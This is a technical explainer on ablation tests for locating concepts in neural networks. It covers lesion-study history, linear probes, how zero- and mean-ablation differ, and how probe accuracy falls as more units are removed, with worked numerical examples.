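# Ablation tests for localising concepts in neural networks: zero-ablation, mean-ablation and the number of units removed

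## What an ablation test measures

In an ablation test, the experimenter overwrites some of a trained neural network's internal values with values that carry no information about the current input, and measures what is lost. Researchers use the test to find out where a network holds a concept, whether in a handful of internal values or in thousands that each contribute a little. Suppose a layer has 768 values, and overwriting ten of them leaves a classifier unable to distinguish singular from plural subjects. Those ten values may hold the concept of grammatical number, but the same result can also come from a poorly chosen replacement value, or from a classifier that happened to use only those ten.

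### Lesion studies

The method comes from neuroscience. Since the nineteenth century, neurologists had inferred what a part of the brain does from what patients lost after damage to it. In the 1920s the American psychologist Karl Lashley made this quantitative by removing measured amounts of cortex from rats and counting their errors in mazes. Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, reported that the maze habit was affected by the amount of damage but not its location. However, damage to the striate area, part of the visual cortex, abolished the habit of telling a bright alley from a dark one, while damage anywhere else did not. Lashley and Wiley, in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, later trained more than 120 operated rats on a maze with eight blind alleys. Errors rose smoothly with the size of the lesion, roughly doubling for every further 10% of cortex removed,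 with no threshold. Lesions of equal size in the motor, touch and visual areas all raised errors about fivefold over intact rats, but lesions in the auditory area raised them only about threefold, and Lashley and Wiley called their evidence on exact equivalence inconclusive. The Dutch physiologist Frederik Buytendijk repeated the rat experiments in 1931. Gruevska (2022), in *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology*, recounts that he doubted the measurement more than the surgery, because he did not think that maze scores showed intelligence. Lashley's work also did not settle whether memories have a location. *The Emergent Engram* reviews more recent work in which neuroscientists report capturing the particular cells active during a learning experience.

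A lesion that harms one ability and spares another is a single dissociation. It is weak evidence that the two abilities are separate, because the harmed one may be more fragile. Lashley's rats lost a complex maze habit after lesions of more than 15% of the cortex but kept a simpler one after lesions of up to 50%. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a stronger design, the double dissociation, in which one patient fails task A and passes task B, while a second patient, with damage in a different place, does the reverse. The second patient rules out the explanation that task A is easier to disrupt. Teuber called this conclusive proof of separate functions. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, argues that it is an inference to the best explanation, which a better explanation could overturn. One rival explanation is that damage to a distributed system with no separable parts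 can also produce double dissociations. *Systemic neuropsychology* points to a substantial literature on such cases, and *Double Dissociation in Artifical Neural Networks* describes the dissociations that follow damage to small networks trained on two tasks. In a language model, the equivalent test would remove the supposed number units and, separately, the supposed tense units, and check whether each removal harms its own concept and spares the other.

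Artificial networks are much easier to lesion than brains. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) notes that silencing a single cell in a living brain is technically hard. In an artificial network, an experimenter can silence any chosen value exactly and record every other value afterwards, then restore the network and try again, so one model can undergo thousands of different lesions.

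### Units, concepts and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, that runs through the whole stack. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. A layer has two main parts, attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention heads move information from one token to another. The MLP block works on each token separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of hidden values, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back to the original size.

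A unit is one coordinate of any of these vectors, and its activation is the number it holds for a given token. Much of the literature says "neuron" instead, in two senses. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use it for a single output dimension of any component. In BERT base, a 2018 language model, a layer's output then has 768 neurons and an attention head's output has 64. Other researchers use the word only for the hidden values of an MLP block. In this sense, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) lists thirteen neurons and one attention head as the circuit for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters. Removing fifty neurons can therefore mean different operations on vectors of different lengths. It is safer to use "unit" for the general case and "neuron" only for the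 hidden values of an MLP block.

In an ablation test, a concept is a property of the input that someone can label. Grammatical number is a convenient example because English verbs agree with their subjects, so the label is clear and a single word shows whether the model got it right. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016) gives the example of "the kids play" but "the kid plays". The task is not trivial, because other nouns can come between the subject and the verb, as in "the men in the park are". Number has also been a candidate for a concept located in specific units. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) studied an LSTM, a type of network that language researchers used before transformers. It identified two units, 776 and 988, that carry the subject's number over long distances, and a third, 1150, that tracks the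 dependency between subject and verb.

To check whether activations contain a concept at all, researchers train a probe. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, set out the recipe: run labelled sentences through the model, save the activation vector at a chosen layer, train a simple classifier to predict the label from the vector, and test the classifier on sentences that it has not seen. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the *d* units,

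s(h) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b,

and answers "plural" when the score s is above zero and "singular" otherwise. High accuracy means that the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It does not mean that the model itself uses the information.

Accuracy needs to be compared with the chance level, which is the highest accuracy a classifier can reach without using the input sentence. With equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, chance is 50%. If 70% of the sentences have singular subjects, a classifier can score 70% by always answering "singular", so a fall from 95% to 70% is a fall to chance.

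Many studies also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen plural sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen singular one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and an uninformative one gives 0.5. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold, which is important when ablation shifts the scores. Suppose that overwriting some units lowers every score by the same large amount, so that every sentence falls below zero. The probe then answers "singular" every time, and accuracy on a balanced set drops to 50%, which on its own would suggest that the concept was gone. But the AUROC is unchanged, because the plural sentences still score above the singular ones as often as before.

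### The steps of the test

The experimenter first ranks the units by how strongly each seems tied to the concept. There are four common ways to do this:

- Probe weight: train a linear probe and sort the units by the absolute size of their weights. A unit with small activations needs a large weight to have the same effect, so Sajjad and colleagues recommend rescaling all units to a common variance first.
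- Difference in class means: take each unit's average activation on plural sentences, subtract its average on singular ones, and sort by the size of the gap. This treats every unit alone and can miss units that are informative only in combination.
- L1 selection: train the probe with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the experimenter keeps the survivors. (An L2 penalty, on the squared weights, tends to share weight among correlated units instead, and ElasticNet mixes the two.)
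- Gradient attribution: estimate how much the model's output would change if the unit's activation changed. Of the four, only this one takes account of what the model does with the unit.

All of these methods are shortcuts, because there are too many possible sets of units to test each one. There are about 2 × 10²² ways to choose ten units from 768, and Sajjad and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard. So when removing the top ten units has little effect, the concept may be widely spread, or the ranking may be bad. Rankings may be unreliable, since Barrett and colleagues report that in image classifiers, a unit's selectivity for one class poorly predicted how much accuracy fell when the unit was removed. Rankings that come from a classifier also depend on its training data. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) found that the classifier's training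 distribution limited the effects of the lesions it guided.

The next choice is k, the number of units to remove. If k is too small, the test may miss most of a concept's units. If it is too large, the removal harms the network whatever the units were doing. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) shows how quickly the second problem can arise. The researchers selected the units most involved in various grammatical phenomena, removed them from language models, and measured the drop in performance on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Removing the top 0.5% of units reduced performance by 5.34% on average, against 0.97% for a random 0.5%. At 5% of units, the drops were 15.17% for the selected units and 12.72% for random ones. The larger removal did more damage, but it was weaker evidence about the selected units because removing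 random units did nearly as much. Since a single value of k can mislead, it is more informative to remove 1, 2, 4, 8 units and so on, and to plot the whole curve.

An ablation test also depends on the value that replaces each chosen unit's activation. Zero-ablation sets it to zero, mean-ablation sets it to the unit's average over a reference set of inputs, and other methods use the unit's activation on a different input. All of these are meant to erase what the unit was signalling about the current sentence, but a constant can still convey information. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an example in Pythia-70M, a small open model. Removing "plural" features from plural subject nouns made the model produce singular verbs, while removing the corresponding "singular" features had less effect. These features are directions found by a sparse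 autoencoder, a tool for decomposing activations, and each can involve many units. The asymmetry suggests that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default. If so, erasing the mark makes the model treat the noun as singular rather than leaving it undecided. On a test set with equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, such a model would score 50% by giving the same answer every time.

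The experimenter then overwrites the chosen units on every test input, at a fixed layer and at fixed token positions. If the experimenter is using stored activations, only a probe receives the altered vector, whereas in a running model all the later layers compute from it.

The last step is to compare the model's performance on the same inputs before and after the ablation. Accuracy is the usual measure, but it registers only answers that flip, so a margin can detect smaller effects. When *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* mean-ablated attention's contribution at the subject's own position, the agreement gap, which measures how far the model favours the correct verb form, fell from 3.48 to 3.43. This 1.5% drop is good evidence that this part of the network hardly matters for agreement.

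### Frozen probes, refitted probes and behaviour

The measurement can come from three places, and they answer different questions.

The experimenter trains a frozen probe before the ablation and applies it unchanged afterwards, so its accuracy depends on the units it learned to weigh. A refitted probe is trained from scratch on the ablated activations and tests whether the remaining units still carry the concept in linear form. The model's own behaviour, such as whether it continues "the men in the park" with "are" or "is", depends on what the later layers needed from the removed units.

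The same ablation can affect a frozen probe, a refitted probe and the model's output differently, without contradiction. Suppose that units 12 and 300 of a layer both encode whether the subject is singular or plural, unit 12 slightly more cleanly, and that a probe with an L1 penalty puts nearly all its weight on unit 12. Removing unit 12 reduces the frozen probe's accuracy to chance. A refitted probe shifts its weight to unit 300 and scores almost as well as before. The model's verbs may not change at all if the later layers used unit 300, or may all be wrong if they used unit 12.

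Lashley's rat experiments are an early example of brain damage causing failure on a test without removing the underlying capacity. Rats with damage to the back of the cortex failed a brightness test, but they could still see brightness and could relearn the habit, with an amount of practice roughly proportional to the size of the lesion.

Of the three, only behaviour gives direct evidence about what the model uses. But after an ablation, the later layers receive a vector unlike any they received in training, and they may fail for that reason alone. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), which compares damaged language models with human patients, therefore treats the pattern of errors after a lesion as a stress test of the model, not as a description of the removed component's normal function.

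### Compact, distributed and redundant concepts

A concept is compact if a few units carry its information and removing those units destroys that information. It is distributed if many units each contribute a little, so removing a few lowers accuracy only slightly. It is redundant if several different sets of units each carry enough information to read it, as units 12 and 300 do in the example above.

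A set of units is necessary if removing it destroys the ability, and sufficient if the ability survives when all other units are overwritten. The few units that hold a compact concept are both necessary and sufficient, whereas a redundant concept has multiple sets that are each sufficient but not necessary. An ordinary ablation test examines only necessity, and only for the read-out in use. Unit 12, for example, was necessary for the old probe but not for the new one. Redundancy is a realistic possibility, since Barrett and colleagues cite studies in which more than 85% of a network's parameters could be removed with little loss of performance.

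Suppose an experimenter removes the ten top-ranked units, and accuracy on singular and plural subjects falls from 95% to 50%. This could happen because only those ten units held grammatical number, as expected for a compact concept. It could also happen because the probe ignored good copies elsewhere, because the replacement value pushed every score to one side of the threshold, or because the removal damaged the layer so badly that any concept would have been lost. Distinguishing these four explanations requires other measurements, including the AUROC, a refitted probe, and the effect of removing ten other units from the same layer.

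## What zeroing and mean replacement do to a linear probe

For a linear probe, zeroing a set of units and setting them to their means produce scores that differ by the same constant on every input. That constant can cause the failure described earlier, in which accuracy drops to chance while the AUROC stays the same.

### The constant offset

Take the probe s(h) = w·h + b, where w·h is the weighted sum of the units, and let S be the set of units to remove. Zeroing deletes their terms from the sum:

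s_zero(h) = s(h) − Σ w_i h_i,

where the sum runs over the units in S. Mean replacement deletes the same terms and adds back the terms for the mean values μ_i:

s_mean(h) = s(h) − Σ w_i h_i + Σ w_i μ_i = s_zero(h) + c, with c = Σ w_i μ_i.

The offset c depends on the weights and the means but not on the input. Adding it to every score doesn't change the order of the scores, so zeroing and mean replacement give the same AUROC. They also leave the same gap between the average scores of the two classes.

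Accuracy can differ between the two ablations because a frozen probe keeps its threshold at zero. The mean-ablated score is above zero exactly when the zero-ablated score is above −c, so mean replacement gives the same predictions as zeroing the units and moving the threshold from 0 to −c. An experimenter who has saved the zero-ablated scores can compute the accuracy under mean replacement without rerunning anything.

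Refitting the probe after ablation usually removes the difference between zeroing and mean replacement, because refitting also sets a new threshold. In the training data, each removed unit is a column of zeros under one method and a column of identical non-zero numbers under the other. A constant column is redundant when the probe has an intercept b, so an unregularised probe with an intercept makes the same predictions either way. The same is true with a penalty on the weights, as long as the penalty excludes the intercept. If the probe has no intercept, or the penalty includes it, a column of means can act as an intercept and the two refitted probes may differ.

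The same identity holds for any linear layer. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, noted that fixing a neuron at a constant is the same as removing it and adjusting the biases of the next layer. Zeroing leaves those biases unchanged, while mean replacement adds to each the neuron's mean multiplied by its outgoing weight. Researchers who shrink networks use this bias correction to limit the damage from removing units. *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2023) converts the average of each removed channel into a bias term.

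Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025) note in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* that replacing a neuron's activation with its mean, μ, gives an expected squared error equal to the neuron's variance, σ². For any other constant a, the error is σ² + (μ − a)², so zeroing gives σ² + μ². If a neuron's activation hardly varies but is far from zero, mean-ablation therefore causes little error and zeroing causes a lot. They removed the 20% of MLP neurons with the lowest variance from DeiT-Base, an image classifier, and moved their means into the biases. Accuracy fell only from 81.73% to 80.87% before any retraining.

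### A two-unit example

Suppose a probe for grammatical number reads two units. Unit A is 10.2 for plural subjects and 9.8 for singular ones, and has a weight of 0.5. Unit B is +1 for plural and −1 for singular, with a weight of 2. The intercept is −5. The scores are then

- plural: 0.5 × 10.2 + 2 × 1 − 5 = 2.1
- singular: 0.5 × 9.8 + 2 × (−1) − 5 = −2.1

Unit B supplies 4.0 of the 4.2 points between the two scores, and unit A supplies 0.2. Nearly all of A's contribution is a constant 5 that cancels the intercept. On a test set with equal numbers of plural and singular subjects, the possible ablations give:

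| Ablation | Plural score | Singular score | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | −2.1 | 100% | 1 |
| A set to zero | −3 | −7 | 50% | 1 |
| A set to its mean, 10 | 2 | −2 | 100% | 1 |
| B set to zero, which is also its mean | 0.1 | −0.1 | 100% | 1 |

Zeroing unit A makes the probe label every sentence "singular". An experimenter looking only at accuracy would conclude that unit A held the concept and unit B was irrelevant, when nearly the reverse is true.

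The ablation in the last row looks harmless only because the example has no noise. With random noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to every score, removing B lowers accuracy to about 58% and the AUROC to about 0.61. Mean-ablating A still leaves accuracy above 99.9% and the AUROC above 0.999. Zeroing A still gives 50% accuracy with an AUROC of practically 1.

Let G be the gap between the two classes' average scores after the ablation, and suppose that mean replacement would leave the threshold halfway between them. Zeroing then causes this kind of failure, with both averages on the same side of the threshold, whenever |c| is greater than G/2. In the example, c is 5 and G/2 is 2.

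Reporting accuracy separately for each class shows when a probe gives every input the same label, because accuracy is 100% for one class and 0% for the other. This can happen because ablation shifted all the scores to one side of the threshold, or because it removed the information the probe uses. For example, replacing every unit in the layer with a constant removes all the information and gives every input the same score. The AUROC distinguishes the two cases because it stays near its original value when the scores have only shifted and is 0.5 when the information is gone.

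### A possible case in the State Stream Transformer

*State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) reports an ablation that looks much like the zeroing of unit A. Aviss modified Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google, so that it could make one to four passes through its layers for each token. The extra passes corrected some answers and made others wrong, so Aviss trained a probe to decide when to stop. The probe reads the activations at the first generated token. The correct label is HALT if the model's answer is right after the current pass but would be wrong after one more, and SAFE otherwise. The 68 HALT cases and 289 SAFE cases all came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Aviss used the same cases to train the probe and to count its errors.

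The probe was a small MLP with 64 hidden neurons, ten of which accounted for 93% of the output. Aviss removed neurons from this probe, not from the separate ten-neuron probe trained later. The final score is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons' activations plus a bias, so the algebra above applies with the probe's hidden neurons as the units.

The intact probe got all 68 HALT cases and 257 of the 289 SAFE cases right. Aviss then zeroed neuron 44, which made the largest contribution, without retraining the probe. The probe still got all 68 HALT cases right but only 10 of the SAFE cases, because it now predicted HALT for 347 of the 357 cases. The average of the two classes' accuracies fell from 94% to 52%. When Aviss instead kept neuron 44 and zeroed the other nine strong neurons, the probe got all 289 SAFE cases right and none of the HALT cases.

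A threshold shift would explain these numbers, and Aviss describes neuron 44 as a "counterbalancing offset". Removing neuron 44 hardly changed the probe's overall linear direction, computed from its weights (r = 0.9954). The probe still weights its inputs in almost the same proportions, so it should rank the cases in almost the same order.

This evidence is good but not conclusive. The computed direction leaves out the nonlinear function between the probe's two layers. Two almost parallel directions can also rank cases differently if they diverge along an axis where the activations vary a lot. Zeroing neuron 44 would also produce the same counts if the neuron were active mainly on SAFE cases and lowered their scores, in which case the ablation would have removed real information. Counts at a single threshold cannot rule this out, but the AUROC of the damaged probe would, as would a run with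 neuron 44 held at its mean. On the present evidence, a threshold shift is the more likely explanation.

A second result in the same work is harder to explain in any other way. Aviss ranked the probe's 5,376 inputs by importance, kept the top K and zeroed the rest. With K = 1,000, the model answered 117 of 198 questions correctly, as many as with all the inputs. With K = 1,500, it answered only 99 correctly. The larger set contains the smaller one, so the drop cannot come from missing information. The errors also went in one direction, with the model never stopping too early but continuing past a correct answer 22 times. Aviss attributes this to the inputs ranked 1,000 to 1,500, which shift the score unless the lower-ranked inputs offset them. In algebraic terms, the products w_i μ_i roughly cancel over the full set of inputs but not over this subset.

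### Choosing the reference set

Mean replacement prevents the shift only if the means suit the probe's threshold. The safest reference set is the probe's training data. Over those inputs, the offset c equals the average contribution that the ablation removed, so the average score does not change. Compared with using the training means, any other reference set shifts every score by Σ w_i (μ_i′ − μ_i), where μ_i′ is the mean over the new set and μ_i is the training mean.

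Researchers compute the mean over different reference sets. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a model component. For mean-ablation, it averages over the task's "corrupted" inputs, which are altered versions of the original prompts. If the original prompts all had plural subjects and the corrupted versions all had singular ones, the mean would reflect only sentences with singular subjects.

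If a fraction p of the reference set is plural, mean-ablation shifts the scores by (p − ½)D compared with a balanced reference set, where D is the part of the score gap between the classes that comes from the removed units. The error is therefore largest for the units that carry most of the concept. In the two-unit example, a reference set that is 90% plural raises the mean of unit A from 10 to 10.16, which shifts the scores by only 0.08 when A is ablated. The same reference set raises the mean of unit B from 0 to 0.8. After mean-ablating B, the scores are 1.7 for plural subjects and 1.5 for singular ones, so the probe classifies every subject as plural. Zero-ablating B would avoid this shift.

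A reference set drawn from one class gives the largest shift, D/2. If the threshold was originally halfway between the classes, both class averages end up on the reference class's side whenever the removed units supplied more than half of the gap. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* used a mean of this kind, averaging over the last tokens of grammatical sentences only, to test what happens when a unit takes its typical value in a grammatical sentence. This was less risky than for a frozen probe, because the researchers scored the model on which sentence of a pair it preferred, and a shift that raised both sentences' scores equally would cancel out.

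The effect of mean replacement also depends on which token positions the mean covers. In image classifiers, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) computed a separate mean for each element of a feature map, the grid of values that a filter produces across an image. The equivalent in a language model is a separate mean for each token position. Suppose a unit averages 4 at the verb and 0 at nine other positions, so its mean over all ten is 0.4. If a probe reads the verb position and gives this unit a weight of 1, replacing the unit's value there with 0.4 lowers the probe's score by 3.6 on average.

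Using a separate mean for each position fixes this but makes the offset vary with position. Zeroing and mean replacement still give the same AUROC within one position, but can give different AUROCs if the experimenter pools scores from several positions. Position-specific means can also reintroduce the concept. If plural sentences tend to be longer, the mean at the final token differs between the classes, so the replacement value carries information about the label. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, avoid mixing positions by grouping prompts with the same task, answer and length in tokens, and computing their estimates within each group.

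### Standardised features

Many researchers standardise activations before training a probe, by subtracting each unit's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, and *Refit the Probe* (2026) both do this with statistics from the training data only. The standardised value is

z_i = (h_i − μ_i) / σ_i,

which is zero exactly when h_i equals μ_i. Zeroing a standardised feature is therefore mean replacement, with the training data as the reference set, even if the experimenter calls it zero-ablation.

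In the two-unit example, the standard deviation is 0.2 for unit A and 1 for unit B. After standardisation, their weights become 0.1 and 2, and the intercept becomes 0. The new weights make it clear how little A contributes, which is another reason to rescale units before ranking them. Setting the standardised A to zero gives scores of 2 and −2, the same as mean replacement.

The result depends on whether the experimenter zeroes the activations before or after standardising them. If the experimenter zeroes the raw activation first and then standardises it with the saved mean and standard deviation, unit A becomes (0 − 10) / 0.2 = −50. Multiplied by its weight of 0.1, this lowers every score by 5, and the probe again answers "singular" for every sentence. Two experimenters could follow the same written description, "we standardised the activations and zeroed the selected units", and get 100%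 and 50% accuracy from the same data.

### Why the equivalence fails inside a running model

The algebra assumes that only a linear probe uses the altered activations, but in a running model, later layers use them too. Guo and colleagues write both ablations as edits to the model's activations. For a feature with activation z along direction d, zeroing adds −z·d and mean replacement adds (r − z)·d, where r is the reference value. The two edits differ by r·d, which is the same for every input at a given position. If the rest of the network were linear, this vector would shift the output by a constant, just as it shifts a probe's score. But the later layers contain normalisation, attention and nonlinear activation functions, so its effect can vary between inputs.

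Normalisation alone breaks the equivalence. Many current models divide each vector by its root mean square before passing it to the next block. Suppose the layer has four units, A, B and two others that stay at 1 and −1. For a plural subject, the vector is (10.2, 1, 1, −1) and its root mean square is 5.17, so B is 0.19 after normalisation. Setting A to its mean makes B 0.20. Setting A to zero lowers the root mean square to 0.87 and raises B to 1.15, about six times its normal size. For a singular subject, changing A from its mean to zero moves B from −0.20 to −1.15. Using zero instead of the mean therefore raises B for plural subjects and lowers it for singular ones, so the difference is no longer a constant offset. In this case, zeroing A makes the classes easier to separate, but it also gives the next block values far outside the range it usually receives.

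*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) argues for using the mean because all components share the residual stream. Zeroing an irrelevant component can therefore disturb relevant ones in later layers, while the mean supplies the information that the reference inputs have in common. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, distinguish two kinds of harm. Replacing a unit's activation with a constant removes its information about the current input, and this loss is the same whatever the constant. The constant can also push the model away from its usual activations, by an amount that depends on the value chosen.

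Zeroing a unit and replacing it with its mean have nearly the same effect when the mean is close to zero. Pochinkov and colleagues found that most of the attention units they examined in RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, were centred on zero. By contrast, an MLP neuron with a ReLU activation function, which turns negative values into zero, has a positive mean if it is ever active. In measurements on running models, zeroing sometimes does more damage and mean replacement sometimes does.

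A linear probe can also predict poorly how an ablation will change the model's output. Guo and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict the output from a feature's activation, then used them to predict the effect of ablating that feature. Across four models, among ablations that had any effect, the probes predicted the right direction in only 17–35% of cases, while predictions from the model's gradients were right in 91–97%. This is partly because the probes used only the activation at the last token, while the ablations changed earlier tokens as well, so a probe predicts no change for a feature that is never active at the last token. The model's response is also nonlinear, and its sensitivity can vary from prompt to prompt along with the size of the edit.

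An ablation and a probe at the same nominal layer may act on different vectors. *Refit the Probe* reports a case at the final block of a Pythia model, where the software returned the activations after the last normalisation step but the ablation changed them before it. The probe therefore received a normalised version of the ablated activations, so zeroing and mean replacement need not give the same AUROC at that layer.

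## How accuracy should fall as more units are removed

The curve of accuracy against k, the number of units removed, can show how many units hold the concept if the experimenter knows what shape to expect from each kind of encoding. For a linear probe, a standard formula from statistics predicts these shapes. A well-chosen replacement value keeps the probe's threshold in place, but it doesn't show how many units are involved.

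### The accuracy formula

Suppose that singular and plural subjects are equally common, and that within each class the units' activations are independent and Gaussian, with each unit having the same standard deviation in both classes. Let d_i be the distance between unit i's two class averages, divided by that standard deviation. Used alone, a unit with d_i = 0 classifies 50% of sentences correctly, and a unit with d_i = 2 classifies 84% correctly.

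A probe adds up the units with weights w_i. After rescaling each unit to a standard deviation of 1, the gap between the classes' average scores is Σ w_i d_i, and the standard deviation of the scores is √Σ w_i². The ratio of the two is largest when each weight is proportional to d_i, and it then equals Δ = √Σ d_i². With the threshold halfway between the classes, each class average is Δ/2 standard deviations from it, so

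best accuracy = Φ(Δ/2) = Φ(½√Σ d_i²),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x, and the sum runs over the units that are left. Fang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions*, state the general result, an error rate of Φ(−Δ/2), for Gaussian variables with any covariance that the two classes share. Independence reduces their Δ² to a plain sum of squares. The worked numbers below are elementary calculations from these formulas, not measurements.

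Under these assumptions, a frozen probe does as well as a refitted one. The best weight for a unit depends only on that unit's own d, so removing other units doesn't change it, and mean replacement with a balanced reference set keeps the threshold halfway between the class means. If the two probes clearly differ in accuracy, the units are not independent, the threshold has moved, or the original weights were poor.

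### Distributed and compact concepts

In a layer of 1,000 units that each have d = 0.1, any one unit alone gives 52.0% accuracy, barely above chance. Together they have Σd² = 10, which gives an accuracy of Φ(1.58) = 94.3%. Removing 10 units lowers accuracy to 94.2%, removing 500 lowers it to 86.8%, removing 900 to 69.1%, and removing 990 to 56.3%.

If only three units carry the concept and share the same total equally, each has d = 1.83. Accuracy again starts at 94.3%, then falls to 90.2% after one removal, 81.9% after two and 50% after three.

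In both cases accuracy depends only on how much of Σd² remains. Each unit removed takes away a third of the compact concept's original Σd² and a thousandth of the distributed concept's. These equal steps are hard to see in accuracy, which falls slowly at first and faster later. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (Das and Geisler, 2020) gives the conversion from accuracy to Δ as Δ = 2Φ⁻¹(a), where a is the best accuracy. Squaring Δ gives Σd², so accuracies of 94.3%, 86.8% and 69.1% convert to Σd² values of 10, 5 and 1. If a concept is spread equally over independent units, plotting Σd² against the number of units removed gives a straight line.

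The conversion is most useful when the probe's accuracy starts near 100%. If Σd² is 40, accuracy starts at 99.9%, and removing half of that total lowers it only to 98.7%, which an experimenter could mistake for no effect. The AUROC has the same problem and starts even closer to its ceiling, since it equals Φ(Δ/√2) under these assumptions. In the 1,000-unit example, it starts at 0.987 and is still 0.943 after half the units are removed.

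### Redundant copies and correlated units

Two units can respond the same way on average and still not be redundant. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, give the example of two independent variables, each with class averages two standard deviations apart. Adding the variables together averages out some of the noise and widens the separation to 2√2 standard deviations, which raises accuracy from 84% to 92%. If the variables were perfectly correlated, they would have the same noise, and adding the second would not improve accuracy.

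Suppose a layer has ten exact copies of a unit with d = 3.16. The accuracy of a refitted probe stays at 94.3% until the last copy is removed, then falls to 50%.

A frozen probe's accuracy may or may not hold until the last copy is removed. It holds if the probe reads only the copies, with equal weights, and removed units are replaced by their means, because each removal then shrinks every score by the same factor and the threshold stays halfway between the classes. But a probe trained on limited data usually puts small weights on irrelevant units as well. If these add noise half as large as the noise from all ten copies together, the frozen probe's accuracy starts at 92.1% and falls to 86.8% after five removals, 72.1% after eight and 62.2% after nine, because the signal shrinks with each removal while the extra noise stays the same. The distributed concept gives the same 86.8% when half of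 its units are removed. A probe that puts all its weight on one copy, like the L1 probe that relied on unit 12, falls to chance when that copy is removed. For this reason, *Refit the Probe* recommends fitting a new probe before interpreting any ablation result.

Real units are rarely exact copies or fully independent. For two units with within-class correlation ρ, Das and Geisler give

Δ² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²).

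With ρ = 0, this is the sum of squares. If both units have the same d, it simplifies to 2d²/(1 + ρ), which shrinks to d² as ρ approaches 1 and the units become copies of each other. Two units with d² = 5 each give an accuracy of 94.3% when independent but 88.1% when ρ = 0.8. Removing one leaves 86.8% in either case, so the removal lowers accuracy by 7.5 points when the units are independent and by 1.3 points when ρ = 0.8.

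When there are many units, even a tiny correlation between them changes the curve. In the distributed example, every pair of the 1,000 units can be given a correlation of 0.01, with d raised to 0.33 so that accuracy still starts at 94.3%. Removing 500 units then leaves 93.5% instead of 86.8%, and removing 900 leaves 88.0% instead of 69.1%. Neuroscientists know this effect from brain recordings. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* explains that information from uncorrelated populations adds up, but shared noise limits it. Trained networks can behave similarly. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) found in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* that a probe on a random 20% of one image classifier's final-layer units was almost as accurate as a probe on the full layer.

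### Concepts that need a combination of units

Correlation can also make a unit useful when it carries no signal by itself. Suppose unit A contains a faint number signal and a large fluctuation, and unit B contains almost the same fluctuation but no signal. A probe can subtract B from A to cancel most of the fluctuation. With d = 0.2 for A, d = 0 for B and a correlation of 0.998, the formula gives 94.3% for the pair, 54.0% for A alone and 50% for B alone. Removing either unit therefore reduces accuracy to near chance, even though neither carries much of the concept by itself. Ranking units by difference in class means would put B last.

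Guyon and Elisseeff give a more extreme case based on the XOR function, in which the label is 1 when exactly one of two units is high. Neither unit predicts the label alone, so removing either one reduces accuracy to chance. Even with both units present, a linear probe's AUROC is always 0.5, although a well-placed threshold can classify up to three of the four combinations correctly. A nonlinear probe can read the concept. The example extends to any number of units if the label is 1 when an odd number of them are high. Accuracy can therefore fall to chance at k = 1 even when a concept involves fifty units.

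Interactions of this kind can distort the results of experiments that remove units one at a time. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, removed parts of a small network that had evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. Deleting neuron 0 had little effect on the score, but deleting only its connection to itself did more damage than deleting any other connection. When they removed many combinations and averaged each neuron's effect across them, neuron 0 was the most influential. They also found pairs in which a second removal restored behaviour that the first had disrupted. A running model's accuracy can therefore rise as k grows, whereas the best accuracy of a probe cannot, because removing units never adds information.

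### Why one value of k is not enough

The table gives the best accuracy a refitted probe can reach on a layer of 1,000 units after the k most informative units are removed. The combined concept is the pair A and B.

| Encoding | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 500 | k = 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed over 1,000 units | 94.3% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 94.2% | 86.8% | 69.1% |
| Compact, three units | 94.3% | 90.2% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
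| Redundant, ten copies | 94.3% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Combined, two units | 94.3% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

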